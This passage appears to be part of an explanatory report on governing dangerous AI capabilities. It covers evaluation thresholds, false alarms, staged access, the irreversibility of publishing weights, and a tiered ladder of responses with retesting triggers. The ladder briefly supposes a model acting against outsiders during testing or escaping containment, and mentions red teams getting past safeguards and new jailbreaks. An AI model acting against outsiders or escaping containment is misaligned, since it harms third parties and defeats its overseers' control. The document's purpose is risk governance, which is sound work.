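Comparing a model with its rivals is most useful for deciding how much a restriction would accomplish. It is a poor way to decide whether the model is dangerous, because a model is no less dangerous when a rival has the same capabilities.

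### False alarms and lost benefits

A rule that catches a larger share of dangerous models will usually raise more false alarms, and the harm these do depends on the response. A few days of retesting does little harm, but delaying a product for months can deprive its users of substantial benefits. Staff who have seen several false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously.

The company can therefore require more evidence for more expensive responses. If the harm is 100, the tool review is worthwhile when the chance of exposure is above 10%, but withholding the release is worthwhile only when the chance is above 42%. If the harm is 200, these thresholds fall to 5% and 21%. Using one threshold for both responses would make the company either too slow to review tools or too quick to withhold releases.

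Withholding also takes a tool away from defenders. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI after the July attack to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. In a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. A company that ignores such benefits when deciding whether to withhold will withhold too often.

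Restricted access can preserve some of these benefits, but a company that considers only a full release or none would miss this option. Suppose the assistant's company first released it only to vetted security teams, averting 80% of the harm at a cost of 15. With a harm of 100, the net gain would be 15.6, slightly more than the tool review's 14.1. With a harm of 200, it would be 46.2, much more than with either the review or withholding.

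The 80% figure depends on good vetting, and the downside would be larger if small organizations had to wait a long time for approval. The difference at a harm of 100 is too small to support a conclusion.

### When a release can't be undone

Every calculation so far assumes that the company can fix a safeguard or remove a tool after the next test, as it can when the product runs on its own servers. It can do neither once it has published the weights, so the margin has to last for as long as people might use the model.

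If the assistant's weights stayed useful to attackers for two years, and elicitation kept adding 2 points a month, the margin would be 48 points and the alarm line 12%. Even the shipped version's 20% would be above it. The right score to use, however, is the 64% the developer reached by retraining the model, because anyone with the weights could retrain it too.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds little risk if it merely reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. A defender of open release could add that better models will be available in two years anyway. But the framework warns that comparing a model with the available alternatives on release day doesn't show how much harm could follow, partly because stronger reasoning makes a successful jailbreak more useful.

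Companies have reason to wait before publishing a model's weights, because they can publish them later but can't withdraw them afterward. A company that keeps its weights private for six months can use that time to learn from how people use the hosted product. The European code lists initially keeping weights private as one example of staged access. Waiting does have drawbacks, especially for researchers and small companies that need to run a model on their own machines.

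### A ladder of responses

A company can use different rules for different decisions. Koessler and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds, with different measures for each. Crossing a lower threshold might mean notifying the board or running more thorough tests, while crossing a higher one could require permission to proceed. Under the European code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable must take the necessary steps and then assess the risk again. Those steps can include adding safeguards, restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

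A ladder for the assistant could combine several of the rules:

| What the company learns | Response | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| Any configuration scores above 60% | Check that the successes are genuine, and secure the laboratory where the model runs | Yes, the developer's setup scored 64% |
| Skilled users could score above 48% | Tell the board, review new tools before adding them, and retest sooner | Yes, they could score 50% |
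| A larger retest can't rule out that skilled users already reach 60% | Strengthen the safeguards and limit risky uses to vetted customers | Not known until the retest |
| Skilled users reach 60% and a red team gets past the safeguards | Withhold the product, or withdraw it | No |
| The model acts against outsiders during testing, or its containment fails | Pause the work until the protections are adequate | No |

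The retest is worth running with 400 tasks instead of 100. A score of 50% would then have a confidence interval of about 45 to 55%, which would make it much easier to rule out that skilled users can already reach 60%. The company could finish the retest in days and might avoid months of unnecessary restrictions.

The rows can apply in any order. A containment failure calls for a pause even if every score is low, and a company planning to publish the weights should apply the third response from the start. A company can also relax its response. If the 64% result turned out to come from leaked answers, the company could lift the extra laboratory controls that depended on it, but it should first check whether the same leak affected the 50% result.

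Developers need to retest after important events as well as on a schedule. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts after a material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tools, agent abilities or release method. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and research papers for techniques that get more capability out of existing models. A new jailbreak that works on many requests, a suspected theft of the weights or a real attack should also prompt a retest.

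Running the full set of tests after every such event would be impractical. The November 2025 version of the framework document hosted by METR provides for lighter tests at some trigger points and full ones at others. When a new scaffold appears, the assistant's company might first try it on 20 tasks. Such a small sample would reveal a 30-point jump in the score but could easily miss a 10-point one, so seeing a jump is a stronger reason to run the full tests than seeing none is to skip them.

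The company should write down its ladder of responses, and name a person responsible for each, before it has results. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. In Clymer and colleagues' firmer example, the developer commits to act before its estimated risk exceeds the limit, by repairing the safeguards that failed or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the product.
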